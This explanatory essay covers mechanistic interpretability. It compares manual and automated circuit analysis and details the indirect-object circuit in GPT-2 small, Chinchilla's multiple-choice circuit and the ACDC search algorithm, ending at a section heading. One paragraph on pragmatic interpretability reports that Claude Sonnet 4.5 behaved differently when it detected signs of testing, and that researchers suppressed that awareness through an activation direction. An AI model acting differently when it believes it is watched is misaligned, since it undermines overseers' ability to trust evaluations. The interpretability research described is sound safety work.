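# Manual and automatic analysis of neural networks: where each fails and whether to combine them

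## Manual analysis, automatic analysis and the argument from scale

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. Engineers design the training procedure, but they do not specify the method the network learns. Training adjusts the network's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, until the outputs are good enough. Anyone who wants to know what method the weights carry out has to run the trained network and examine or alter its intermediate values.

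In manual analysis, a person chooses the experiments, reads the results and writes the explanation, even if software runs the computations. In automatic analysis, an algorithm or an AI model does at least one of those tasks. The field began with manual analysis. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes researchers of the mid-2010s who went through the neurons of language networks one by one and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. The usual argument for automation is that networks are now too large to analyze this way, while the usual argument for keeping people involved is that machines make errors that their own scores do not show.

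### The parts of a transformer

The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. For every token it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token. Each layer then adds its output to these numbers.

A layer consists of attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer. The attention heads carry information between positions in the text. For each token, a head computes a set of weights over that token and the earlier ones, and copies in a weighted mix of what the stream holds at those positions. The MLP layer works on each token separately. It expands the token's list of numbers into a longer one, applies a simple non-linear function to every entry, and projects the result back down. The entries of the longer list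 are the neurons. An activation is any value the network computes for a particular input, such as the output of a head or neuron. Activations change with the prompt, unlike the network's learned weights, which are fixed after training.

If one leaves aside some rescaling, the stream after layer $\ell$ is a plain sum:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k)$$

Here $h_0$ is the initial encoding, and the other terms are what the heads and MLP layers have added so far. This sum makes transformers easy to study one part at a time, because a researcher can subtract a single term, or swap it for another, and let the rest of the network run. A component is any part that a researcher treats as one unit in such an operation, such as a head, an MLP layer or a neuron. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers have studied heavily since, has 144 heads (12 in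 each of its 12 layers), 12 MLP layers and 36,864 neurons.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. This makes them harder to label than a neuron that is strongly active only at the word "blue" and that pushes the output towards blue things when its activation is increased. Researchers have therefore moved from neurons towards features. A feature is a direction in the network's activations, in effect a fixed combination of many neurons, that researchers take to stand for one concept. To find features, they often train a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features from a large set.

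A circuit, finally, is the subset of components and connections that carries out a given behaviour.

### Ablation and activation patching

To show that an attention head contributes to a model's output, one has to intervene on the head, because it can be active without contributing. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this kind of work with a study by Hanna, Liu and Variengien. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", GPT-2 small continues with a two-digit number above 17. The metric is the probability the model assigns to numbers above 17 minus the probability it assigns to the rest.

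Ablation removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting its output to zero or to its average over many prompts. If the metric drops, the component mattered. But the network may never produce a zero or an average there when running normally, so part of the damage may come from the unusual value rather than the lost information.

Activation patching gets around this by borrowing a value from a real run. First the researcher runs the model on a corrupted prompt, in which the war starts in 1501, so that practically any ending year would do, and saves the activations. Then comes a run on the original prompt with one component's activation overwritten by its saved value, while everything downstream computes as usual. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, the causal importance of a set of components $S$ on input $x$ is

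$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]}))$$

where $f$ is the model, $M$ the metric and $\tilde h_S$ the borrowed activation. With invented numbers: if the metric is 0.80 on the clean run and 0.35 once a certain head has its activation from the 1501 prompt, the head scores 0.45, and it presumably carried information about the 17. A score near zero is harder to read. The head may be irrelevant, or another component may have stepped in when the first one failed.

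Hanna, Liu and Variengien used such experiments to trace a path through the model. Early components respond to the "17", and late MLP layers raise the scores of the years above 17.

### The five steps of a circuit study

Conmy and colleagues describe the workflow behind this and several similar studies as three steps, after which the researcher interprets what is left. Counting interpretation as a step and adding a final check makes five.

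1. Choose a behaviour. A person notices something that the model does, writes prompts that bring it out along with corrupted versions that do not, and settles on a metric. Software can fill templates with names and dates by the thousand, but someone still has to think the behaviour worth studying.
2. Choose the units. The researcher can treat the model as a graph of heads and MLP layers, or go down to neurons or features, or split every node by its position in the text. A sparse autoencoder finds units by itself, though a person decides how many features it may have and where in the network to apply it.
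3. Localise, that is, find which components and connections belong to the circuit. A person starts at the output, patches the connections that lead into it, keeps those that matter and works backwards. An algorithm can do all of this.
4. Explain, that is, state what each component does. A person looks at the tokens from which a head copies, or at the text that makes a neuron active, guesses at its function and devises a test. Language models can now write such guesses as well.
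5. Evaluate. The standard measure is faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit, run on its own with everything else patched to corrupted values, reproduces the full model's behaviour. Software computes the number. A person decides what number is good enough.

That last decision is less trivial than it looks, because Barez and colleagues estimate that a typical circuit explains only 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour it is supposed to account for. Faithfulness also doesn't measure errors in step 4. If a circuit contains exactly the right heads but the description of one of them is wrong, the score stays the same. Finding errors in the explanation requires a separate test, such as predicting what the head will do on a new kind of prompt.

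Localisation was the step people were most glad to automate. Even just asking which of GPT-2 small's 144 heads belong to a circuit allows $2^{144}$ possible answers, roughly a 2 followed by 43 zeros. Nobody tests them all, but the shortcuts are slow too. As *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) points out, every patching measurement requires another run of the model. At the level of detail that Conmy and colleagues chose, GPT-2 small has some 32,000 connections to measure.

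Two papers seem to disagree about how much of circuit discovery has been automated. According to *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025), automated methods have largely replaced manual circuit discovery. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes circuit discovery as still labour-intensive, combining causal experiments with meticulous manual reading of weights and activations. Both can be right, because the first paper uses the term for finding the subgraph (step 3), while the second also includes understanding the algorithm that the subgraph runs (step 4). Claims about automation are hard to compare without knowing which steps each author means.

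### Search algorithms, fixed pipelines and agents

"Automatic" covers three rather different arrangements. In one, a search algorithm such as ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues introduced, takes over localisation. A person supplies the prompts, metric, graph and threshold, and the algorithm returns a list of connections with no account of what they do. The same inputs and settings give the same list. The search involves no language model and no judgement about meaning.

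A fixed pipeline automates explanation. People set the experiments in advance, and a language model only interprets the results, in one pass. In the version that Barez and colleagues call classical, one model reads text on which a feature is strongly active and writes a one-sentence hypothesis about the feature. Another model uses that sentence to predict how active the feature will be on new text. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. OpenAI labelled the neurons of GPT-2 XL this way. The pipeline doesn't check whether the selected text is suitable, so if the feature represents something the examples don't show, the label will miss it.

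An agent is a language model that chooses its own experiments, runs them with tools and revises its hypothesis. In principle it can cover every step from the choice of units onwards, and it can detect that its examples were misleading and collect others. It can also stop too early or report only the experiments that worked. A person therefore has to check the agent's whole investigation. With a search algorithm, they have to check the prompts and the threshold, and with a fixed pipeline, they have to check the label against evidence that the pipeline did not use.

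### The argument from scale

The argument for automation is mostly an argument about quantity. It has two premises that people state and one that they tend to leave out:

1. The number of units and behaviours to explain grows with the model.
2. The human time that each of them takes does not fall.
3. The supply of human time does not grow as fast as the models do.

It follows that purely manual study covers a shrinking share of each new generation of networks.

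GPT-2 XL, the largest model of the GPT-2 family, has 48 layers with 6,400 neurons each, or 307,200 in total. If a person needs 10 minutes to look at one neuron and write down what it does, the whole model would take 51,200 hours, or about 26 working years of 2,000 hours each. GPT-2 small would take the same person about three years.

A large company could hire 26 people and finish 26 working years of labour in a year, but that figure understates the work needed. GPT-2 XL dates from 2019 and is tiny by the standards of 2026. Ten minutes is enough only to label a neuron, perhaps badly if it is polysemantic, and not to explain how it works together with others. Features can also far outnumber neurons. Barez and colleagues speak of analysing millions of them in the largest models, and a single million at 10 minutes each would take 83 working years.

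One could challenge the second premise by choosing bigger units, but it is not obvious that this saves time, because coarser units lower the count and raise the time per unit. GPT-2 XL has only 1,200 attention heads and 48 MLP layers, which a person could inspect in little more than five weeks at 10 minutes each, but nobody can explain an MLP layer in 10 minutes. Its 6,400 neurons do not become simpler when counted as a single object, and Barez and colleagues remark that heads and MLP blocks are mostly not understandable at sight. Better tools may help more. A good display of a neuron's activations shortens every later inspection, and the analysis still counts as manual.

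A more serious objection is that only a few behaviours may matter. Someone who wants to know why a model refuses certain requests does not need labels for the neurons that handle Portuguese verb endings. Barez and colleagues describe a school they call pragmatic interpretability, whose members hold that useful safety work does not require full understanding. Their example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved differently when there were signs that it was being tested. Researchers found a direction in its activations that they could use to suppress its awareness of being tested, and then observed how it behaved. They did not need to understand the rest of the model, or even fully understand how the awareness worked. The argument from scale fails for a task like this, because the amount of work depends on the question and hardly at all on the size of the network.

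The argument from scale applies again when the question is whether a model contains anything dangerous that nobody has thought of. The rival school, ambitious interpretability, wants complete understanding because a partial account cannot rule out a hidden failure. People may also be unable to pick out the important parts without first looking at all the parts. Choosing 500 features that bear on deception from a list of a million requires at least rough labels for the whole list, and only a machine will write that many. So the objection that people need to analyse only the important parts holds for known behaviours but is much weaker for unknown ones.

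The argument also fails if understanding one part explains many others. The best evidence for this is the induction circuit. In a text that runs A B C A B, a model should predict that C comes next. Researchers found two heads in a small two-layer transformer that do this together. One writes information about each token into the position after it. The other uses that information to find the position that followed the earlier B, and copies the C from there. Larger models show the same principle, so understanding it once makes the next network easier to understand. In *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of more than 300 works, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) state the general hope that if different networks learn similar features, studying one of them in depth is much more likely to teach something about the rest.

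It is unclear how far an explanation found in one network applies to others. Barez and colleagues note that the induction mechanism becomes more complicated in larger models, and an intervention that steers one model on a task may not work on another. The sample of tasks studied is also skewed. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review, criticizes "streetlight interpretability", in which researchers pick tasks because they are simple to define and study, and reports that attempts on arbitrary circuits have gone less well. Induction is simple and useful, so one would expect many networks to share it. Explanations from other networks are least likely to cover a network's unusual parts, where unforeseen failures might occur.

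Even if the argument from scale is sound, it shows only that people will not finish the work alone. It gives no reason to trust the labels a machine writes instead. Because someone will rely on those labels, a million of unknown quality may be worse than a thousand good ones. Barez and colleagues add that one explainer model can repeat the same systematic mistake on every feature it handles, whereas human investigators are at least somewhat independent of each other.

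### Automate, combine, or repair the method first

Räuker and colleagues were among the early critics of how much human labour circuit analysis requires. They wrote that many of its successes concerned toy models and took intensive effort from experts, sometimes many hours for a subnetwork that did something very simple. They wanted machines to generate interpretations and people to screen them. In the same survey, they insisted that interpretability techniques produce hypotheses, not conclusions, and that a hypothesis counts for something only once it has led to predictions that came true. Together, these demands make a coherent programme in which machines generate hypotheses, tests determine which ones to keep, and people review the results.

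Stephen Casper, one of the survey's four authors, went further in a 2023 blog post. He argued that the hard part of mechanistic interpretability is coming up with a good hypothesis about the mechanism, which is like writing a program from examples of what it should do. In his view, researchers had avoided this problem by studying tasks so easy that a person could guess the mechanism. But people train neural networks for tasks that nobody can program by hand, so he expected the mechanisms that matter in practice to be ones nobody would guess. He concluded that the only mechanistic interpretability work the AI safety community should prioritise was work on generating mechanistic hypotheses automatically.

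A commenter under the post thought "automating" was a slightly too high bar, given how useful human thought is. The commenter preferred to aim for a mixture of human labour and computation in which the labour grows far more slowly than the network, for example not at all or with the logarithm of its size. A network with ten times the neurons of GPT-2 XL would take ten times the hours if labour grew in proportion to size, but only about 18% more if it grew with the logarithm.

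The commenter seems to have the stronger argument. Casper's premises show that the whole enterprise cannot depend on human guessing, but they do not establish that nothing else deserves priority. Manual studies also supply the known answers needed to check automatic methods. Still, the commenter's condition is stricter than it sounds, and some sensible proposals fail it. Barez and colleagues suggest that experts audit a random fraction of all automatic explanations, for example 5%. For the neurons of GPT-2 XL that is 15,360 explanations, or 2,560 hours at 10 minutes each, and the work doubles whenever the network doubles in size. A random sample of fixed size would meet the condition. Checking 400 explanations would take about 67 hours and give the overall error rate to within about 5 percentage points, however large the network is, but it would not identify which of the remaining explanations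 are wrong.

Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, list scaling circuit discovery among the field's unsolved problems and are more critical of the automatic methods. They write that researchers typically isolate circuits by manual inspection, and that the main obstacle is the number of candidate subnetworks. Algorithms that delete connections one at a time avoid this problem, but they may be too slow for extremely large models and can miss backup components, which become active only when the main one fails. GPT-4's labels for neurons had high error rates. Anwar and colleagues still recommend more and better automation, along with larger units of analysis and a focus on features relevant to alignment failures. Casper co-wrote both this paper and the one by Räuker and colleagues, so the two papers' agreement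 on the need for automation is not fully independent.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* focuses on the method rather than the labour it requires. The review holds that some steps can already be usefully automated, but that the procedure has faults whether a person or an algorithm carries it out. The methods that scale are approximations, useful for proposing candidates that researchers must then test by intervention. Some components work against the behaviour under study, and a search for components that improve the metric will miss them. A person following the procedure by hand may happen to notice such a component and wonder about it, which is how researchers found several in the indirect-object circuit of GPT-2 small. An algorithm following the same procedure misses them in every network it processes.

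## Circuits traced by hand in GPT-2 small and Chinchilla

GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object of the second clause, so researchers call the task indirect object identification, or IOI. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced by hand how the model does it. As far as they knew, this was the largest end-to-end explanation anyone had attempted of a natural behaviour in a language model. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task as a test bed, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows that GPT-5 can describe the circuit from memory.

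The researchers picked the task because a simple rule solves it: list the names, remove any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. They wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with 100 first names and short lists of places and objects. They measured performance by the difference between the logits of the right name and the wrong one, where a logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

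### Backwards from the answer

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output towards the input. They first wanted to know which heads act directly on the final scores. Ordinary activation patching does not show this, because overwriting a head's output also changes every later head that reads it. An early head that only detects the second "John" would have a large effect on the answer, even though it affects the output only through several other heads.

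They therefore devised path patching, which measures the effect of a head along chosen routes only. It needs a sending head, a receiver (the final output, or one input of a later head) and a second prompt with the crucial information removed. Here the second prompt had three unrelated names, as in "When Peter and Anna went to the store, Ruth gave a drink to", so that no name was repeated. The procedure takes four runs of the model:

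1. Run the original prompt and save all activations.
2. Run the three-name prompt and save all activations.
3. Run the original prompt again with the sending head set to its value from the three-name prompt and every other head frozen at its original value. Record what arrives at the receiver.
4. Run the original prompt once more, with only the receiver set to the recorded value and everything after it computing as usual.

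The drop in logit difference in the last run measures the sender's effect on the receiver, excluding any effect that passes through other heads. MLP layers between them recompute normally, so effects that pass through those layers count as direct.

When the final output was the receiver, only a few late heads mattered. Patching three of them, in layers 9 and 10, sharply lowered the logit difference. At the last word, "to", these three directed on average 59% of their attention to "Mary". The researchers guessed that these heads copy whichever name they attend to, and called them name movers. To test this, they computed what each head would write if it attended only to a single name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

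The same measurements turned up two heads with the opposite effect. Patching them raised the logit difference, so they normally make the right answer less likely. These negative name movers attend to names as ordinary name movers do, but lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues noticed them because they plotted the effect of every head, increases as well as drops. They speculated that the negative heads make the model less confident, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily, but did not test this.

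The researchers next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". An attention head computes a query from the current token and a key from each token it can attend to, and gives more weight to positions where the two match. The information it copies from those positions is called the value. The researchers suspected that the queries explained the preference for "Mary", so they made the name movers' queries the new receiver. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 stood out. When the researchers patched all four, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The four heads therefore suppress attention to the repeated name, and the researchers called them S-inhibition heads, with S for the subject.

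These heads could be passing on either of two things: which name to avoid, or which position. To separate them, the researchers took the heads' outputs from altered prompts, in which they had replaced the names or swapped the order of the first two. A simple sum describes the results:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

$S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 if the position information is the original and −1 if it is reversed. $S_{\text{tok}}$ works the same way for the identity of the name, and is 0 if the name is random. Position matters more than twice as much as identity. When both were reversed, the model favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary".

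The S-inhibition heads mostly attend to the second "John", so information about the position of the first "John" must already be stored there. Another round of path patching, with the S-inhibition heads' values as the receiver, found two groups of earlier heads that supply it. Duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first. Induction heads attend to the word after the first "John", here "and", and depend on previous token heads that have marked this word as following "John". In the induction circuit described earlier, the induction head would copy "and" as its prediction. Here, later heads use its output as a pointer to the position of the first "John". The researchers did not find out how the pointer works, and for lack of time they skipped several checks on the duplicate token and induction heads, including a closer analysis of the heads' weights.

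After tracing the circuit back to the beginning of the network, the researchers checked whether they had missed any heads, since every class had more than one member. They removed all three name movers at once, and to their surprise the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated path patching on the damaged model, they found that other heads had replaced the name movers. They kept the eight most influential of these as backup name movers, using a cut-off they call arbitrary. Before the removal, four of the eight had behaved much like weak name movers, while one seemed to track the subject of the sentence instead. After the removal, one of the negative heads began to raise the logit of the right answer.

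The cause may be dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any single one, but this too remained a guess. Researchers found the backup heads only because they doubted a finished result and ran one more experiment.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The finished circuit has 26 heads: three name movers, two negative name movers, eight backup name movers, four S-inhibition heads, three duplicate token heads, four induction heads and two previous token heads. (The abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* on the conference's website gives 28, so the number changed between versions.) The 26 heads are 18% of those in GPT-2 small, but the paper reports 1.1% because it counts each head at each token position separately.

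To test the circuit, the researchers ran the model with every head outside it knocked out. Knocking out a head meant replacing its output with its average over three-name prompts built from the same template. Write $M$ for the whole model, $C$ for the circuit, and $F(C)$ for the average logit difference when only $C$ is left intact. The first test is faithfulness, which asks for a small value of

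$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

The circuit missed the model's 3.56 by 0.46, or 13%, so it reproduced 87% of the performance.

Suppose, however, that a model contains two separate mechanisms, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A circuit with only one of them would be perfectly faithful and still leave out half of what the model does. The second test, completeness, is meant to catch this. For every set $K$ of heads in the circuit, removing $K$ should do the same damage to the circuit as to the whole model:

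$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \text{ is small for every } K \subseteq C$$

Testing every subset of 26 heads at every position is infeasible, so the researchers sampled subsets. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads gave small differences. A greedy algorithm that built $K$ by adding whichever head looked most damaging at each step found sets with differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. That is nearly the gap between a model that does the task and one that has no preference between the names. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not tell from them what the circuit lacked.

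Minimality, the third test, asks whether every head $v$ in the circuit is needed. For each one there should be some set $K$ of other heads such that, once $K$ is gone, removing $v$ as well makes a clear difference:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)| \text{ is large for some } K \subseteq C \setminus \{v\}$$

With three of the four S-inhibition heads removed, the circuit's logit difference is 1.01. Removing the fourth lowers it to 0.24, so that head's score is the drop of 0.77. All 26 heads passed, though some only barely. Two of the backup heads score 0.04, about 1% of the full model's logit difference, and only after all the name movers and negative heads are removed.

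Faithfulness alone does not show that a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads and fewer of the early ones, and it was about as faithful as their full 26-head circuit. Random knockouts and the removal of whole classes of heads showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete. The extra heads also made the explanation more detailed, and most of the evidence favours including them. But under the greedy search, which was the hardest test, the full circuit did no better than the simpler one.

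If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating "Mary" should confuse it. The researchers tested this explanation by inserting a short sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one in which John gives something away. The model then scored "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the ordinary prompts. Mentioning "John" a third time in the same place did not have this effect, so the extra sentence alone was not the cause. The result supports the general idea more than the details. The researchers acknowledge that such examples could have been found without knowing the circuit, and the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the analysis does not cover.

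### Multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla

GPT-2 small has 117 million parameters. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) applied much the same methods to Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model with 70 billion. Chinchilla has 80 layers of 64 heads, or 5,120 in all. The task was to answer questions from MMLU, a collection of about 16,000 multiple-choice exam questions, with the options labelled A to D.

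The task suited the study because smaller versions of Chinchilla had some of the knowledge it required but could not turn that knowledge into a letter. The 7-billion-parameter version chose the right letter 26% of the time, about chance, but reached 32% when the researchers scored it on the text of the answers instead. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 68% on letters. Lieberum and colleagues studied only how the model gets from the right answer to its letter, not how it finds the answer.

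Localisation turned out to be cheaper than one might expect. Because the residual stream is a sum, the direct contribution of a component $c$ to the final logits is

$$\Delta_c = \frac{1}{r} W_U f_c$$

where $f_c$ is the component's output at the last token, $W_U$ is the matrix that converts the residual stream into logits, and $r$ is a scaling factor. A single run of the model gives this number for every component, whereas path patching needs new runs for each head. The researchers compared each component's contribution to the correct letter with its average contribution to all four, over 128 prompts. Out of 5,200 heads and MLP layers, 45 accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect: 32 heads and 13 MLP layers. The researchers then took the activations of all 45 from a prompt with a different correct letter and patched them into the run together. This recovered most of the model's performance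 on the prompt from which the activations came.

The researchers grouped the heads by their attention patterns and note that the boundaries between groups are not sharp. Correct letter heads attend from the last token to the letter of the right answer. Single letter heads attend mostly to one fixed letter, whichever answer is right. Uniform heads spread their attention over all four letters. The researchers hypothesise that amplification heads strengthen an existing signal. One step earlier in the circuit, they found content gatherers, which attend to the text of the right answer and influence where the correct letter heads attend.

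The heads that write the answer attend to the letters themselves. This rules out an algorithm in which the model copies each letter to the text of its option, finds the right text and reads the letter off there. A transformer can only pass information forward, and each letter comes before its option, so the position of "B" cannot contain anything about the text of option B. The model therefore most likely determines the right answer first and looks up the letter afterwards.

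So localisation by hand also worked in a model with 600 times the parameters, at least for the last part of the circuit. Even there, some measurements conflicted. Direct contributions leave out what later components do in response, so Lieberum and colleagues also patched each of the 45 components to get its total effect. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. On prompts where B was correct, nearly all 45 appeared to hurt the answer. They suspected backup behaviour like that in GPT-2 small, could not explain the result for B, and decided not to use total effects to narrow their list.

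The researchers had less success explaining how the correct letter heads work. To find out what information the heads match on, they collected the heads' queries and keys on 1,024 prompts and looked for the directions in which these varied most. With queries and keys reduced to the top three directions, the heads performed as well as before on the ordinary questions. In the most influential head, the keys for A, B, C and D formed four clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron, and the queries for each correct letter pointed towards the matching cluster.

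The three dimensions seem to encode a letter's place in the list to some extent, mixed with something specific to the letters A to D. If they encoded only the place, the query would stand for "third item", for example, and the third letter's key would match it. The researchers tested this explanation by changing the prompts. It held when they changed the punctuation between the options and when they removed the introductory sentence. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capitals such as O, E, B and P, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did the task badly, and the correct letter heads put almost no attention on the numbers.

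The researchers also wrote the heads' function as a few lines of pseudocode, with variables such as "item_nums", but warned that such names are only approximately correct. The code doesn't show what the heads would do with options labelled 1, 2, C and D.

The account of GPT-2 small has similar gaps, such as the unexplained pointer, so the gaps in the Chinchilla account don't show that large models are harder to explain. In a forum post also titled *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Nanda, one of the study's seven authors, guessed that features are messy at every size, and took this as a reason to work on small models, where experiments are faster. The larger model did take more labour. Nanda described the project as "a many month manual slog", though it covered only the last part of one skill, on six MMLU topics that the researchers had picked because Chinchilla was good at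 them. The paper calls for as much automation as possible, provided that faithfulness and completeness don't suffer.

### What later checks of the circuits found

DeepMind never released Chinchilla's weights, so outsiders could not repeat the study. GPT-2 small is public, and researchers have scrutinized its indirect-object circuit for years, starting with those who discovered it.

*Some lessons learned from studying indirect object*, a companion post, describes an early mistake in the knockouts. The researchers first replaced a head's output with its average over ordinary prompts, all of which repeat a name. This removed the information about which name was repeated but kept the information that one was. Knocking out the duplicate token heads and induction heads, two classes in the eventual circuit, therefore seemed to make little difference. The researchers corrected this by averaging over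 prompts with three different names.

The researchers never knocked out the MLP layers when testing the circuit. Removing any one of them except the first did little damage, which seemed to justify leaving them aside. But removing all of them except the first reduced the logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1, so that the model favoured the wrong name. The MLP layers therefore contribute something essential that the 26-head account doesn't explain.

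One author later re-tested the circuit with causal scrubbing, a stricter method that replaces whatever is irrelevant under the hypothesis with values from other prompts, and reported the results in a comment under the post. With the MLP layers left free, the circuit kept 50% of the logit difference, compared with 87% in the original test. With only the direct connections between its heads preserved, it kept 22%. In both cases the results varied so much between prompts that the wrong name probably had the higher logit on many of them.

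Part of the gap between 87% and 50% probably comes from what each test leaves intact. Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as a set of connections between heads, but their original test kept or removed whole heads. Each head they kept therefore retained all its connections, including those missing from the circuit diagram. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) varied similar choices about the test and found the circuit's score highly sensitive to them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on a simple copying task in other models. Keeping all the outgoing connections of the chosen components, rather than only those the circuit specifies, raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. The 87% is therefore a result about 26 heads with all their connections, and is much weaker evidence for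 the diagram.

Faithfulness compares two averages, so a circuit that scores too high on half the prompts and too low on the other half can show no error. According to another comment under the companion post, a peer reviewer raised this problem before publication. The researchers acknowledge in the post that the model's logit difference varies by about 40% between prompts for reasons they don't understand, and that different templates might use somewhat different circuits. They may have found only the circuit that was most active overall.

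A later post, *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, ran GPT-2 small on about nine million prompts, covering every combination of names, places and objects in half of the original templates. The model gave a higher logit to the wrong name in 1.348% of them, and these failures were unevenly distributed. When Lisa gives something to Katie, the average logit difference is 0.02, so on average the model scores the two names almost equally. An explanation of how the model succeeds on average does not reveal this. The check needed little more than computing time, since a program can run every prompt without anyone having to guess in advance that prompts with Lisa are unusual.

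Makou and colleagues cite further evidence that the account depends on the inputs. In 2024, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found that the circuit fails systematically on some harmless prompts that it is supposed to cover. In 2026, Franco and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each prompt and found that the circuits fell into families. These findings suggest that the 26 heads combine several related circuits, but neither shows that the name movers or the S-inhibition heads don't exist.

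Circuits that look different may also do the same thing. Makou and colleagues used ACDC, a search algorithm, to extract 75 circuits for their copying task from five models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Circuits from repeated runs contained different connections but were interchangeable. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits was enough for at least 99% of their performance. If the same holds for indirect objects, another careful team could have traced a different circuit in GPT-2 small and been equally right. This matters because researchers judged several later search algorithms by how much of the hand-traced circuit they recovered.

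## Algorithms that search for the circuit

Wang and colleagues traced the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small by patching backwards from the output, and read the results of each experiment before choosing the next. ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), the search algorithm by Conmy and colleagues, also works backwards from the output, but without anyone reading the results along the way. It applies one test to every connection in the model and deletes the connections that turn out not to matter.

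### Deleting connections one at a time

ACDC treats the model as a graph whose nodes are the heads, the MLP layers, the input and the output. Whatever a component adds to the residual stream is available to all later components, so an edge runs from each component to every later one. Conmy and colleagues also gave each head separate nodes for its query, key and value, so the graph for GPT-2 small has 32,923 edges.

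Deleting an edge means that the receiver gets the sender's value from a corrupted prompt, while the sender's other edges stay as they were. The algorithm then compares the pruned model's next-token probabilities with those of the full model. Its measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \ln \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

Here $P(t)$ is the probability that the full model gives token $t$, and $Q(t)$ is the probability that the pruned model gives it. The divergence is zero when the two models agree on every token. If the full model gives "Mary" 90% and "John" 10%, and the pruned model gives them 80% and 20%, the divergence is about 0.04.

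Write $G$ for the full model, $H$ for what is left of it so far, and $H_{\text{new}}$ for $H$ without the edge under test. ACDC deletes the edge for good if

$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

and otherwise restores it. A person picks the threshold $\tau$. The algorithm starts with the edges that lead into the output, taking senders in later layers first. It then moves back through the components and does the same for the edges into each of them.

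Take an invented model with head A in layer 1 and heads B and C in layer 2. Leaving aside the edges from the input, it has five edges. With $\tau = 0.05$, a run might go like this:

| Edge under test | KL before | KL without the edge | Rise | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C → output | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | keep |
| B → output | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 | delete |
| A → output | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | delete |
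| A → C | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.30 | keep |
| A → B | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | delete |

The remaining circuit is A → C → output. The last deletion does no damage, because B no longer has any outgoing edges. The threshold limits the damage from each deletion but not the total, so in a graph with tens of thousands of edges, many small losses can add up.

### Recovering circuits that people had already traced

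On the greater-than task, in which GPT-2 small has to complete the year a war ended, ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit that researchers had already traced by hand, and they covered all five of its component types. Conmy and colleagues' version of that circuit has 262 edges, so ACDC left out about three quarters of them. Some of the omitted edges may be superfluous, because Conmy and colleagues had connected every component in one group to every component in the next without testing each link.

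On the indirect-object task, ACDC returned a circuit with nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had traced by hand, but it missed the negative name movers. When Conmy and colleagues lowered the threshold from 0.0575 to about 0.004, ACDC included them, along with several heads that are not in the hand-traced circuit. It is hard to say whether these extra heads are mistakes, because the hand-traced circuit also has gaps. Conmy and colleagues warn that their "ground truth" probably contains needless edges and lacks important ones.

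Conmy and colleagues ran one test that did not depend on earlier manual analysis. They scrambled the weights of a small transformer, which destroyed its ability to continue repeated sequences, and then searched it for a circuit for that behaviour. Any good circuit found there would be spurious. The circuits ACDC found in the intact network matched the original model's outputs much more closely than those it found in the scrambled one. Two older pruning methods were somewhat more prone to finding circuits that did not exist.

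### Estimating every edge at once

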